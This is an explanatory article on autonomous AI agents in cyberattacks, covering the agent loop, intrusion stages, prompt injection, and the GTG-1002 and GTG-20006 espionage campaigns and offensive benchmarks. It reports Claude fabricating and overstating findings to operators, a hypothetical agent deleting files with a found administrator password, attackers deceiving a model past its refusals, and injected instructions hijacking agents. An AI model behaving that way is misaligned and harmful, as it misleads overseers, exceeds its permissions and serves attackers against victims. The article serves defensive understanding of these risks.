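# Autonomous AI agents in large-scale cyberattacks and in the spread of malware and errors

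## AI agents, intrusions and malware: the basics

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools, see the results and choose its next step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and sort email. The same design suits breaking into computers, much of which is trying something, reading the result and trying something else. Attackers have used agents for this since at least 2025. Agents are also worth attacking, because many of them hold the passwords and permissions of the people they work for. Even without an attack, an agent can make a damaging mistake. The subject therefore combines the study of language models with two older ones, computer intrusion and malware (software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer).

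### The agent loop

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the agent framework, turns some of that text into action. A person sets a goal, such as finding the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday. The framework sends the model the goal and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser and a calendar. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request to use one of them. The framework carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer. If the first website returns an error, the model receives the error message and can try a different site. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop stops when the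 model finishes the task or the loop reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows. Both connect a model to tools, but developers fix the order of steps in a workflow in advance, while in an agent the model chooses the order. This makes agents useful when nobody can predict how many steps a job will take, but it also lets errors compound, because a wrong conclusion at the third step becomes part of the text that the fourth step depends on.

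Frameworks also provide memory. A model works only from the text it receives, so anything it needs later in a long task or on another day must be stored outside the model and fed back by the framework. Tools often need credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a system who is making a request. An agent with someone's email credential can do whatever that credential allows in the mailbox.

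A framework can also run several agents together. One model, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, hands each part to a worker and combines the results. The workers can run at the same time. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, leaves the user out of his definition of an agent because another model may set the goal in such systems. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted a similarly broad definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covers at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools, possibly with sub-agents and possibly with little or no human oversight. Parallel workers let one attacker pursue many targets at once. They also pass text to one another, so a malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent.

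### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with what the intruder does there. Security specialists divide intrusions into stages. Many use the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, whose October release notes, *Updates* (2026), count 15 stages and 227 techniques for company networks. A coarser division is enough here, and it draws on *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020). That paper examined how much of the work ordinary software already did before language models were widely used. It cautions that any list of stages makes intrusions look more orderly than they are, because attackers skip and merge stages.

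**Choosing targets and reconnaissance.** Some attackers target one particular organisation, and others break into any machine they can. Reconnaissance means gathering information about a target, such as who works there, which of its machines face the internet and what software they run. Automated scanners have done the technical part since the late 1990s, and by 2020 they were constantly scanning most devices on the internet.

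**First entry.** An attacker can get in by deceiving a person, typically with a fraudulent email, or by logging in with a stolen or guessed credential. In a well-documented intrusion that began in 1986, the intruder tried common account names and passwords by hand and got in more than 5 percent of the time. An attacker can also use an exploit, which is code or input that uses a flaw in software to make it do what it should not. A flaw is a zero-day if attackers can use it before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. A known flaw, or n-day, has already been published or fixed, but attackers can still use it against systems whose owners have not installed the update. Well before 2020, free tools offered thousands of ready-made exploits for known flaws and could help match them to a target, but people still did most of the work of finding new flaws and writing exploits for them.

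**Gaining privileges and lateral movement.** An intruder's first account is often an ordinary one, so the next task is to gain an administrator's powers. Lateral movement means going from one breached machine or account to others in the same organisation, often with credentials found on the first. This step, too, has long been automated. Software that collects stored credentials and reuses them on neighbouring machines dates from the 2010s, and worms, which are malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help, were spreading by 1988.

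**Theft or damage.** Finally, the intruder copies data, locks files for ransom, diverts money or breaks something. A script can copy every file of a given type but cannot easily identify the important ones. Buchanan and colleagues describe Chinese hackers who wanted the plans of an American cargo aircraft but could not take everything without arousing suspicion. The hackers sent lists of thousands of file names to an aviation expert in Canada, who manually marked the ones worth stealing.

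Ordinary automation thus worked well when its developer knew in advance what the program would encounter. Two attacks on Ukraine's power grid show how far such automation could go. In 2015, the attackers opened circuit breakers by clicking through the control screens themselves, apparently learning the system as they went. A year later, they had malware that could find and switch the breakers without a human operator, but only because its developers had built in the necessary knowledge of such systems. When a fixed program encounters something its developer did not foresee, it fails or contacts the attacker for instructions. Buchanan and colleagues give this as one reason attackers keep a communication channel open to their malware.

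A language model can take over part of that human role. It can read a configuration file in an unfamiliar format, work out from an error message why an attempt failed, choose another approach, and judge from file names which files look valuable. It can also use what it finds at one stage to decide how to approach the next. Buchanan and colleagues expected most attackers to have little use for machine learning, because existing tools served them well and learning systems required relevant data and expertise. They added that this could change if the techniques became more accessible. Language models have largely made them so, because an attacker can use one without collecting data or training anything.

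Attackers first adopted AI for the early stages of an attack. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used the model to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. The sample covers only one company's models and only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages cannot be generalised to all attackers. The number of techniques an attacker used was also a poor measure of how dangerous they were. The group behind a 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It stood out because it had built software that let the model chain the stages together and make decisions during the operation.

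### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and the model follows that line instead of assessing it as part of the application.

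*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this kind of confusion to a weakness in the old telephone network, which carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switches. The fix, in the 1980s, was to send the control signals through a separate channel. Developers can now remove a similar weakness in databases by telling the database which parts of a request are only data.

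A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page the agent opens as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it computes a likely next token. Developers insert labels into the sequence to mark which passages come from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give the user's words more authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects those labels. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from that activity alone, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could not rely on wording. When they applied the classifiers to injected text, the results followed the text's style rather than its label, so a web page passage phrased like a user's request registered as a user's request. In 1,000 attempts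 to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

How reassuring a good score on a resistance test is depends on why the model ignores injected commands. It might recognise that the text came from outside, in which case new phrasings should fail too. Or it might ignore a command because it resembles attacks from its training, in which case an unfamiliar one may succeed. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on this resemblance to known attacks, and cite earlier studies in which human testers succeeded almost every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

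David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for database injection attacks. That judgement is based on how current models work, and researchers are still looking for ways around the problem. Whether or not they succeed, David C's suggestion to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" still holds. Such a deputy is a program with its own powers that an outsider can trick into using them on the outsider's behalf. The harm an injection can do then depends on which tools and credentials the agent can use.

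### Three degrees of autonomy

Accounts of AI in cyberattacks use "autonomous" for different things, which can be sorted by what people did during the event. In an assisted attack, a person does the work with AI help, such as asking a chatbot to explain an error message. In a supervised attack, the agent does the work and a person approves key steps. In an unattended attack, no person acts between launch and result. The same scale can be applied to harmless uses and accidents. A product's description is not enough to determine how autonomous an agent was in a given event. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, uses a four-step scale based on the same principle and grades each event by how independently the agent actually acted.

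An agent's degree of autonomy is also separate from the share of the work it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a developer's account of an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work, but the attack was still supervised because people stepped in at critical decisions. When the report appeared in February, nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system outside the laboratory. According to the report, agents broke down over long sequences because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. By November, Google was attributing the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

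A program can run unattended without being able to adapt, as the worm of 1988 did by following fixed rules. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) similarly distinguishes automation from autonomy, using "autonomy" only for systems that can make independent decisions in unpredictable surroundings. AI agents can run an intrusion unattended and adapt as it unfolds.

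In the research that *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reviews, most attacking agents operate without human approval, while defensive agents more often wait for a person to confirm. This is probably partly because experimental attackers often run in isolated test environments, where a mistake does little harm, while a defensive agent that blocks the wrong machine can interrupt a real business.

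### Three ways in which agents cause harm

An attacker can use an agent as a tool. For example, a thief might tell an agent to go through the websites of every hotel in a town and break into any booking systems that are missing updates. An agent that complies is doing what its operator wants, and has not malfunctioned or been tricked into serving the wrong person.

An agent can also be a compromised carrier, which means that it belongs to an honest user but follows an attacker's instructions, or that the attacker controls its tools, memory or credentials. For example, an office manager's email agent opens an invoice that contains hidden text, follows the instructions in it, and copies the same text into its replies, where the recipients' agents read it. This is prompt injection, but agents can be compromised in other ways. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, sorts them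 into eight classes, including tampering with tools, planting false material in memory, corrupting the add-on skills that agents install, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. In every case, the possible damage depends on the agent's reach, meaning all the systems, accounts and other agents that its permissions let it change or instruct.

An agent can also become an unintended attacker or a source of error without an adversary. For example, a user might ask an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent finds a locked folder, opens it with an administrator's password from an old note, and deletes the only copy of last year's accounts.

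Official bodies draw some of these lines too. NIST separates attacks on agents from the risk that an uncompromised model will do harm anyway, and its request for information excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, from six cyber agencies in five countries, similarly separates threats to agents from the risks posed by agents' own behaviour. Tests have paid less attention to harm without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in one widely cited test of agent security involved an attacker. They classed 92 of their own 487 records as safety failures with no adversary, and in 87 of those a real party suffered the consequences. They warn that their counts reflect what people choose to publish and do not measure how often agents fail.

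No single protection works in all three situations. A model that refuses to help burglars may still follow an instruction hidden in an invoice, and a perfect filter for hidden instructions would not have saved the accounts on the shared drive.

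## How AI agents carry out an intrusion, stage by stage

Two espionage campaigns, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002 and GTG-20006, show how attackers have divided the work of an intrusion between agents and people. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's term for attackers who misuse AI. Both groups used Anthropic's Claude models, so the company could see their requests and the models' responses. It could see much less of what they did without Claude.

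### GTG-1002: about 30 targets and a handful of breaches

The main account of this campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing its extent, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of breaches, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports up to four. Anthropic is highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the US of using the subject to smear China.

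The attackers worked through Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs as well as write them. They built a framework that connected it to ordinary security software, most of it open source, such as network scanners and password crackers. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs and assigned them to sub-agents. A sub-agent might receive a batch of credentials to test without being told the purpose of the wider operation. The framework stored the results, used them to set the next job, and could resume a campaign days later without a person having to reconstruct its progress. The attackers also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, because Anthropic trains it to refuse to help with attacks.

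People chose the targets. After an operator entered one, the agents began reconnaissance, working on several targets at a time and keeping separate records for each. They catalogued hundreds of services on the targets' systems and noted possible weaknesses. In one of the successful breaches, they also mapped the internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases.

To get in, the agents looked for a flaw in a system they had found, wrote an exploit, tested whether it would work and reported to the operator, who had to approve the attack before it went ahead. In an example from Anthropic's report, the agents spent one to four hours on this stage, including the entry and a first look around inside, while the operator spent two to ten minutes.

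The agents then collected credentials from the breached systems, tried them on other systems and recorded where each one worked. The operators reviewed the results and decided whether to use the credentials on especially sensitive systems.

The agents worked most independently when stealing data. In one example from Anthropic, they spent two to six hours on one database. They extracted account records, identified high-privilege accounts, created an account for later access, sorted the material by intelligence value and wrote a summary. The operator needed five to twenty minutes to review the results and approve the final selection. The hackers Buchanan and colleagues described had needed a human expert for this kind of sorting.

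Throughout the campaign, the agents also kept written records of what they had found and done, which let one operator take over from another. Anthropic saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams once the first intrusions had served their purpose. What those teams did, and whether they used AI, is unknown.

In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that each intrusion campaign needed a person at perhaps four to six critical decision points. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that operators did little more than tell Claude to continue or stop, or ask whether it was sure about a result that looked wrong. Anthropic considered this an escalation from a case it had found in June 2025, in which people directed the agent throughout. People still supervised the GTG-1002 attack, but Claude ran unattended for hours at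 a time.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up, so the operators had good reason to ask whether it was sure. It reported credentials that did not work, and some of its critical discoveries turned out to be public information. Klein said that it exaggerated its access and that "that's what required the human review". Such errors can compound, since the next sub-agent may spend hours on a login that does not exist. Anthropic concluded that the attackers had to validate every claimed result carefully and called the problem an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it did not publish an error rate. A few minutes per stage seems too short for careful validation, unless most of the checks were as simple as trying a password.

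### What "80 to 90%" measures

The most quoted number from the report is the share of the work done by AI, which Anthropic has defined in three ways. In the full report, AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people contributed an estimated 10 to 20% of the total effort. In the shorter post, AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified under oath in December 2025 that the attackers automated about 80 to 90% of the work "that previously required humans to do" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

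Tactical work and work that previously required humans are different quantities. The first excludes choosing the targets and building the framework, which people did, and the second excludes whatever scanners and scripts could already do.

Anthropic said it based its conclusion on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it did not explain how it turned these into a percentage. The percentage depends heavily on what is measured. In the two examples above, the agents accounted for between 86 and 99% of the time. Their share of the commands would probably be higher, but their share of decisions about whether an attack should go ahead would be close to zero, since the operators made those themselves.

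The pace is good evidence that people were not doing the work by hand. At the peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the error the next day.) But a simple script can also send several requests a second, so speed alone does not show how much judgement the model exercised. Anthropic also noted that the model took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a reader.

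### Doubts about the 2025 report

Critics objected first to the lack of technical evidence. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025), of the University of Melbourne, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the addresses of the computers it came from. Investigators normally release these so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Without them, a company could not check whether it had also been attacked, and outsiders had nothing to compare with Anthropic's account. Murray also wondered how the attackers had made Claude Code more reliable than it usually is, and suggested that Claude Code's false reports might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded.

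Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes academics who disagreed about how new the campaign was. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and thought existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Mitrokotsa called the campaign "a hybrid model", in which AI coordinated the work under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details believable, including the AI's invented findings and the low success rate, but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but that the largely self-driven coordination was new. Anthropic had released no logs, so they could judge only whether its account was plausible.

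Mitrokotsa's description fits Anthropic's own stage-by-stage account better than the company's headline does. The shorter post calls the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", but according to the full report, people approved each escalation. The comparison with ordinary scripts is less convincing, because a script could have run the scans and tested the passwords but could not easily have judged which data were worth stealing. Anthropic published nothing that would settle whether Claude judged this well.

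Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by The Stack, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic did have something to gain. Its report recommends that security teams try AI for defence, and Graham used the same testimony to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. But the campaign ran on Anthropic's own closed model, so it is weak evidence for restricting open ones. The company also admitted that its safeguards had not prevented several breaches and that its product had made things up. A company inventing a story to promote its model would probably have left out those admissions, so outright fabrication is unlikely, though the admissions do little to support the percentage.

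Later accounts have filled only some of the gaps. Graham testified in writing that most of the intrusion attempts failed and that Anthropic shared technical indicators with its partners, so some outsiders have evidence, but the public still cannot check it. MITRE ATT&CK has added the campaign to its catalogue, but the entry relies on the same source for every technique it lists, so it is not independent confirmation. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues added that the group had breached government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They did not revisit the percentage, and they too work for Anthropic.

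### GTG-20006: agents in a continuing espionage operation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main espionage case is a group called GTG-20006. At least one of the operators speaks Russian, and Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, including ministries, embassies, defence and intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and the group was particularly interested in military drones.

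GTG-1002's operators gave their framework a target, and it carried out the attack in phases. GTG-20006 instead used AI in separate automated workflows for different parts of a continuing operation.

During reconnaissance, AI identified the email and remote-access systems that organisations used and drew on public sources to compile lists of people to target. To gain entry, the group relied mainly on phishing, or tricking people into giving up access. Its workflows researched and registered web addresses, set up the servers, sent the messages and watched for victims. The operator stepped in mostly to revise the workflows' written instructions.

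Once the group had access, it used AI to run commands on victims' systems, collect credentials and move through their networks, while a person made each targeting decision. AI then extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some tasks ran unattended, including scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage. The group also automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. In Anthropic's view, this shifts the burden back to defenders, because a new detection may no longer slow a capable attacker for long.

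The group took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied its parts and what unannounced product was coming. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa, and broke into at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels to reach travellers connected with Ukraine.

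Anthropic does not estimate what share of these results the group could have achieved without AI. The case study reports no fabrications like the invented credentials in GTG-1002. Newer models may have made fewer such mistakes, the operators may have caught them, or Anthropic may have left them out, since its account mostly lists the group's successes. The case study is therefore less useful for learning where agents fail than the 2025 report, which gave more detail about each stage.

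It has better outside support, however. Microsoft (2026) described the hotel Wi-Fi campaign in July, two months before Anthropic's report, and observed the attackers using AI to support "a significant portion" of their operations. It linked them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft could study the attacks from the victims' side. It also analysed the attackers' software, and the style of the comments in one program suggested that AI might have helped write it. Anthropic's report also included indicators of compromise for GTG-20006, which answers Murray's main objection for this campaign, but not for the earlier one.

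Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its account is not fully independent. The account confirms that the campaign took place and that AI played a substantial part in it. Anthropic is still the only detailed source on the division of work between the operators and their agents.

### The work that stayed with people

In both campaigns, people chose the targets and designed the systems that the agents ran in. They also kept some control inside the victims' networks. GTG-1002's operators approved the move to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data, while GTG-20006's operator directed the agents from one target to the next. In the GTG-1002 campaign, agents did reconnaissance, tested credentials, sorted data and kept records with little human help. In the GTG-20006 campaign, agents also took over much of the work of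 phishing and maintaining access. Anthropic likewise found that people remained heavily involved across the cyber operations in its September report, where they selected targets, reviewed results and turned what they found into money.

It is less clear how much skill the human part requires. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Anthropic and outside experts agreed, soon after the 2025 disclosure, that effective AI-driven attacks still needed skilled people. By September 2026, Anthropic was arguing that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, partly because anyone can now download a ready-made attack framework. Downloading a framework saves an attacker from building one, but it does not help a novice recognise an agent's false report of success. That remains an obstacle unless agents' claims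 have become more reliable or the novice can test them simply by trying them.

People also stayed involved for different reasons. GTG-1002's operators had to check results because Claude's reports were unreliable. A spy agency might want its staff to choose which ministry to spy on, or how much data to risk removing, even if its AI agents never made a mistake. The number of human decisions in a campaign is therefore a poor measure of what its agents could have done alone.

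A smaller campaign gives some idea of what happens when the operator leaves more to the agent. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained the working files of a hacker based in Zhuhai, China, including logs of the agent's activity. While carrying out one of the hacker's instructions, the agent had made the whole working folder readable from the internet. Unlike the critics of the GTG-1002 report, the researchers could read for themselves what an attacking agent had done.

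In a May 2026 session, the hacker gave an initial task to the agent, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions. The agent picked a program with a known flaw, found 84 installations of it and identified one running a vulnerable version, but that installation's settings blocked the attack. The agent judged the program not worth pursuing, compared ten product families and switched to a product with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three vulnerable versions, none of which could be breached without a login. It scanned more than 50 others, again without success.

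The same hacker, working by hand with conventional scripts, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The comparison is loose because the manual attacks used different flaws against different targets. Unit 42 also thought the agent failed only narrowly and would have got in if the settings had been less careful. Still, the agent breached nothing, even though it chose its own targets and adapted sensibly to each obstacle.

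The agent could choose targets because the hacker would accept any vulnerable system in this part of the campaign. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 wanted information from specific kinds of organisation, so their operators had more reason to choose targets themselves. The hacker in Zhuhai made a similar distinction and attacked a government body in Malaysia by hand, returning over several days and adjusting the attack along the way.

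More autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful. According to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches in its September report. Agents lowered the cost of each attempt and let attackers pursue more targets at once, but the damage still depended on who the targets were and what the attackers found.

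## What controlled tests show about agents' attacking skills

Reports of real attacks seldom show how often agents fail. In a controlled test, researchers choose the target, record every attempt and can repeat the test with another model. They can also switch off a defence to measure its effect. But an agent that succeeds against a target built for testing may not succeed against a real one, and tests vary widely in realism.

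### Puzzles and known flaws

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, which people also use for training and competitions. The organisers plant a weakness in a small system and hide a piece of text, the flag, behind it. The player submits the flag to prove that the attack worked. The puzzles are cheap to run and easy to score, but unlike an intruder on a real network, the player knows that a solution exists.

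Before April 2025, no model could complete a set of expert-level puzzles from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Just Security reports a similar jump on expert-level challenges from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Leading models scored almost zero on these until mid-2025 and 60% by late autumn.

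*CyberGym* tests agents on 1,507 known flaws from 188 real software projects. Agents get the code and a description of each flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The best agents in the original study succeeded about 20% of the time, and the study also uncovered 34 zero-days. By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, scored 85.6% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. A high score shows that an agent can navigate a large, unfamiliar codebase. But triggering a flaw may only crash the program, and an attacker usually wants to control it.

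### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could take that further step. Academic researchers designed the benchmark. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. The benchmark's 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, such as video and encryption software; 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser; and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

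In each task, an agent receives the target's source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to use these to write an exploit that makes the target run unauthorized code. The researchers put a flag where only such code can reach it. The agent can attack a running copy of the target repeatedly and reset it after a crash.

An attempt counts as a success only if the agent captures the flag by exploiting the assigned flaw. A second AI agent judges this by reading the record of the attempt. To test this step, two of the researchers judged 58 attempts by hand. One AI judge agreed with them on all 58, and another agreed on 56.

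The results below date from May 2026. Each agent had one attempt per task and a two-hour limit. The researchers used special access programmes that turn off the companies' safety filters. For the first two columns of figures, they also switched off standard defences in the target software.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the assigned flaw | Successes that survived standard defences |
|---|---|---|---|
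| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags by exploiting flaws other than the assigned one, and Mythos Preview captured 69 that way. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw would not work and searched the program for another. The researchers exclude these cases to compare models on the same problem, but an attacker could use any of these flaws.

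The last column is closer to what an attacker would face, because most real systems have such defences. One of them randomises where a program's code and data sit in memory, so an exploit cannot rely on fixed locations. Mythos Preview's 45 remaining successes are 5% of the benchmark. The weaker models lost almost all of their successes, which suggests that old defences still stop an attacker with only a middling model.

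The models differed most on the kernel tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 22, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one. Kernels are hard to exploit partly because other processes keep changing the contents of kernel memory, and partly because a failed attempt reveals little about what went wrong.

Cost was not much of an obstacle. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, including failures, which comes to about $260 per successful exploit.

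Nobody can score 100% on the benchmark, because some flaws can crash a program but cannot give anyone control of it. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that the benchmark's designers estimate 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with defences off. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model, gives Astra a score of 42.4%, which would be roughly 60–70% of the highest possible score. It lists OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 30.3%, Mythos 5 at 28.4% and Mythos 5.1 at 30.4%.

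Part of the rise since May comes from longer attempts. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol without a time limit, though it says this made little difference because the models are so fast. Extra time helped Mythos Preview, which was still solving new tasks after two hours when Wang and colleagues let it run for six, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within 30 minutes. Neowin reports that the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 39.5% by June, so Astra's lead over the best earlier OpenAI model is smaller than its lead over Sol.

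A model may also have read about old flaws during training. OpenAI tried to allow for this by making a new version of a second benchmark, ExploitBench, on which Astra had scored 100%. The new version used 20 serious V8 flaws from the previous three months, and Astra's score fell to 39%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the agents had to break into official releases of Chrome, and some of the new flaws may not make that possible. Astra also found two zero-days during the test, which it cannot have remembered.

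### Cyber ranges

An exploit is only one part of an intrusion. Researchers test the rest on a cyber range, an isolated network built for practice attacks. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from reconnaissance to full control. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

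AISI then received a newer version of the same Anthropic model, which became the first to complete both of the institute's ranges. TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that it completed The Last Ones, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts, and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

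In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing. Suppose all 32 steps are equally likely to succeed and one failure ends the attempt. An agent that succeeds at each step about 96% of the time then completes the range three times in ten, while one that succeeds about 98% of the time completes it six times in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can often retry, but this calculation helps explain how models went so quickly from losing their way in long attacks, as the *International AI Safety Report* described in February 2026, to finishing some of them.

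Tests from another group show the same improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes ten long attack scenarios in which an agent has to plan, adapt and recover from its failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

Most tests leave out a company's security staff, who could interrupt a long attack at any point. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that testers should move beyond puzzles and passive targets and include active defenders. Results from Irregular's shorter tasks suggest how much including defenders might matter. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, a large improvement over the older model, Sol. At evasion, which means avoiding detection, Astra scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%.

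### Live networks and human professionals

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gave professional testers and AI agents the same job on a university's live network. The study's own agent framework, ARTEMIS, compared well with the professionals and cost much less.

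The university's network was a more realistic target than any range, but the attack was not realistic, because the IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. The study is therefore a better guide to how agents compare with people than to how either would fare against an alert defender. It also had too few participants for a meaningful statistical test. Participants had at most ten hours of active work, whereas most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The short limit may have favoured software that can start on many machines at once over people who were still learning the network. The study dates from December 2025, so it does not cover Mythos Preview or later models.

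Irregular's FrontierCyber tests use real targets and no human competitors. The model is given a goal, such as reading protected data, on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some challenges require finding a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's finds included a zero-day in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server.

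Irregular sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human expectations of difficulty don't reliably predict what an agent will solve.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets, meaning those with every available protection in place. OpenAI's assessment sounds more alarming because it classes Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened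 targets when given only a broad goal.

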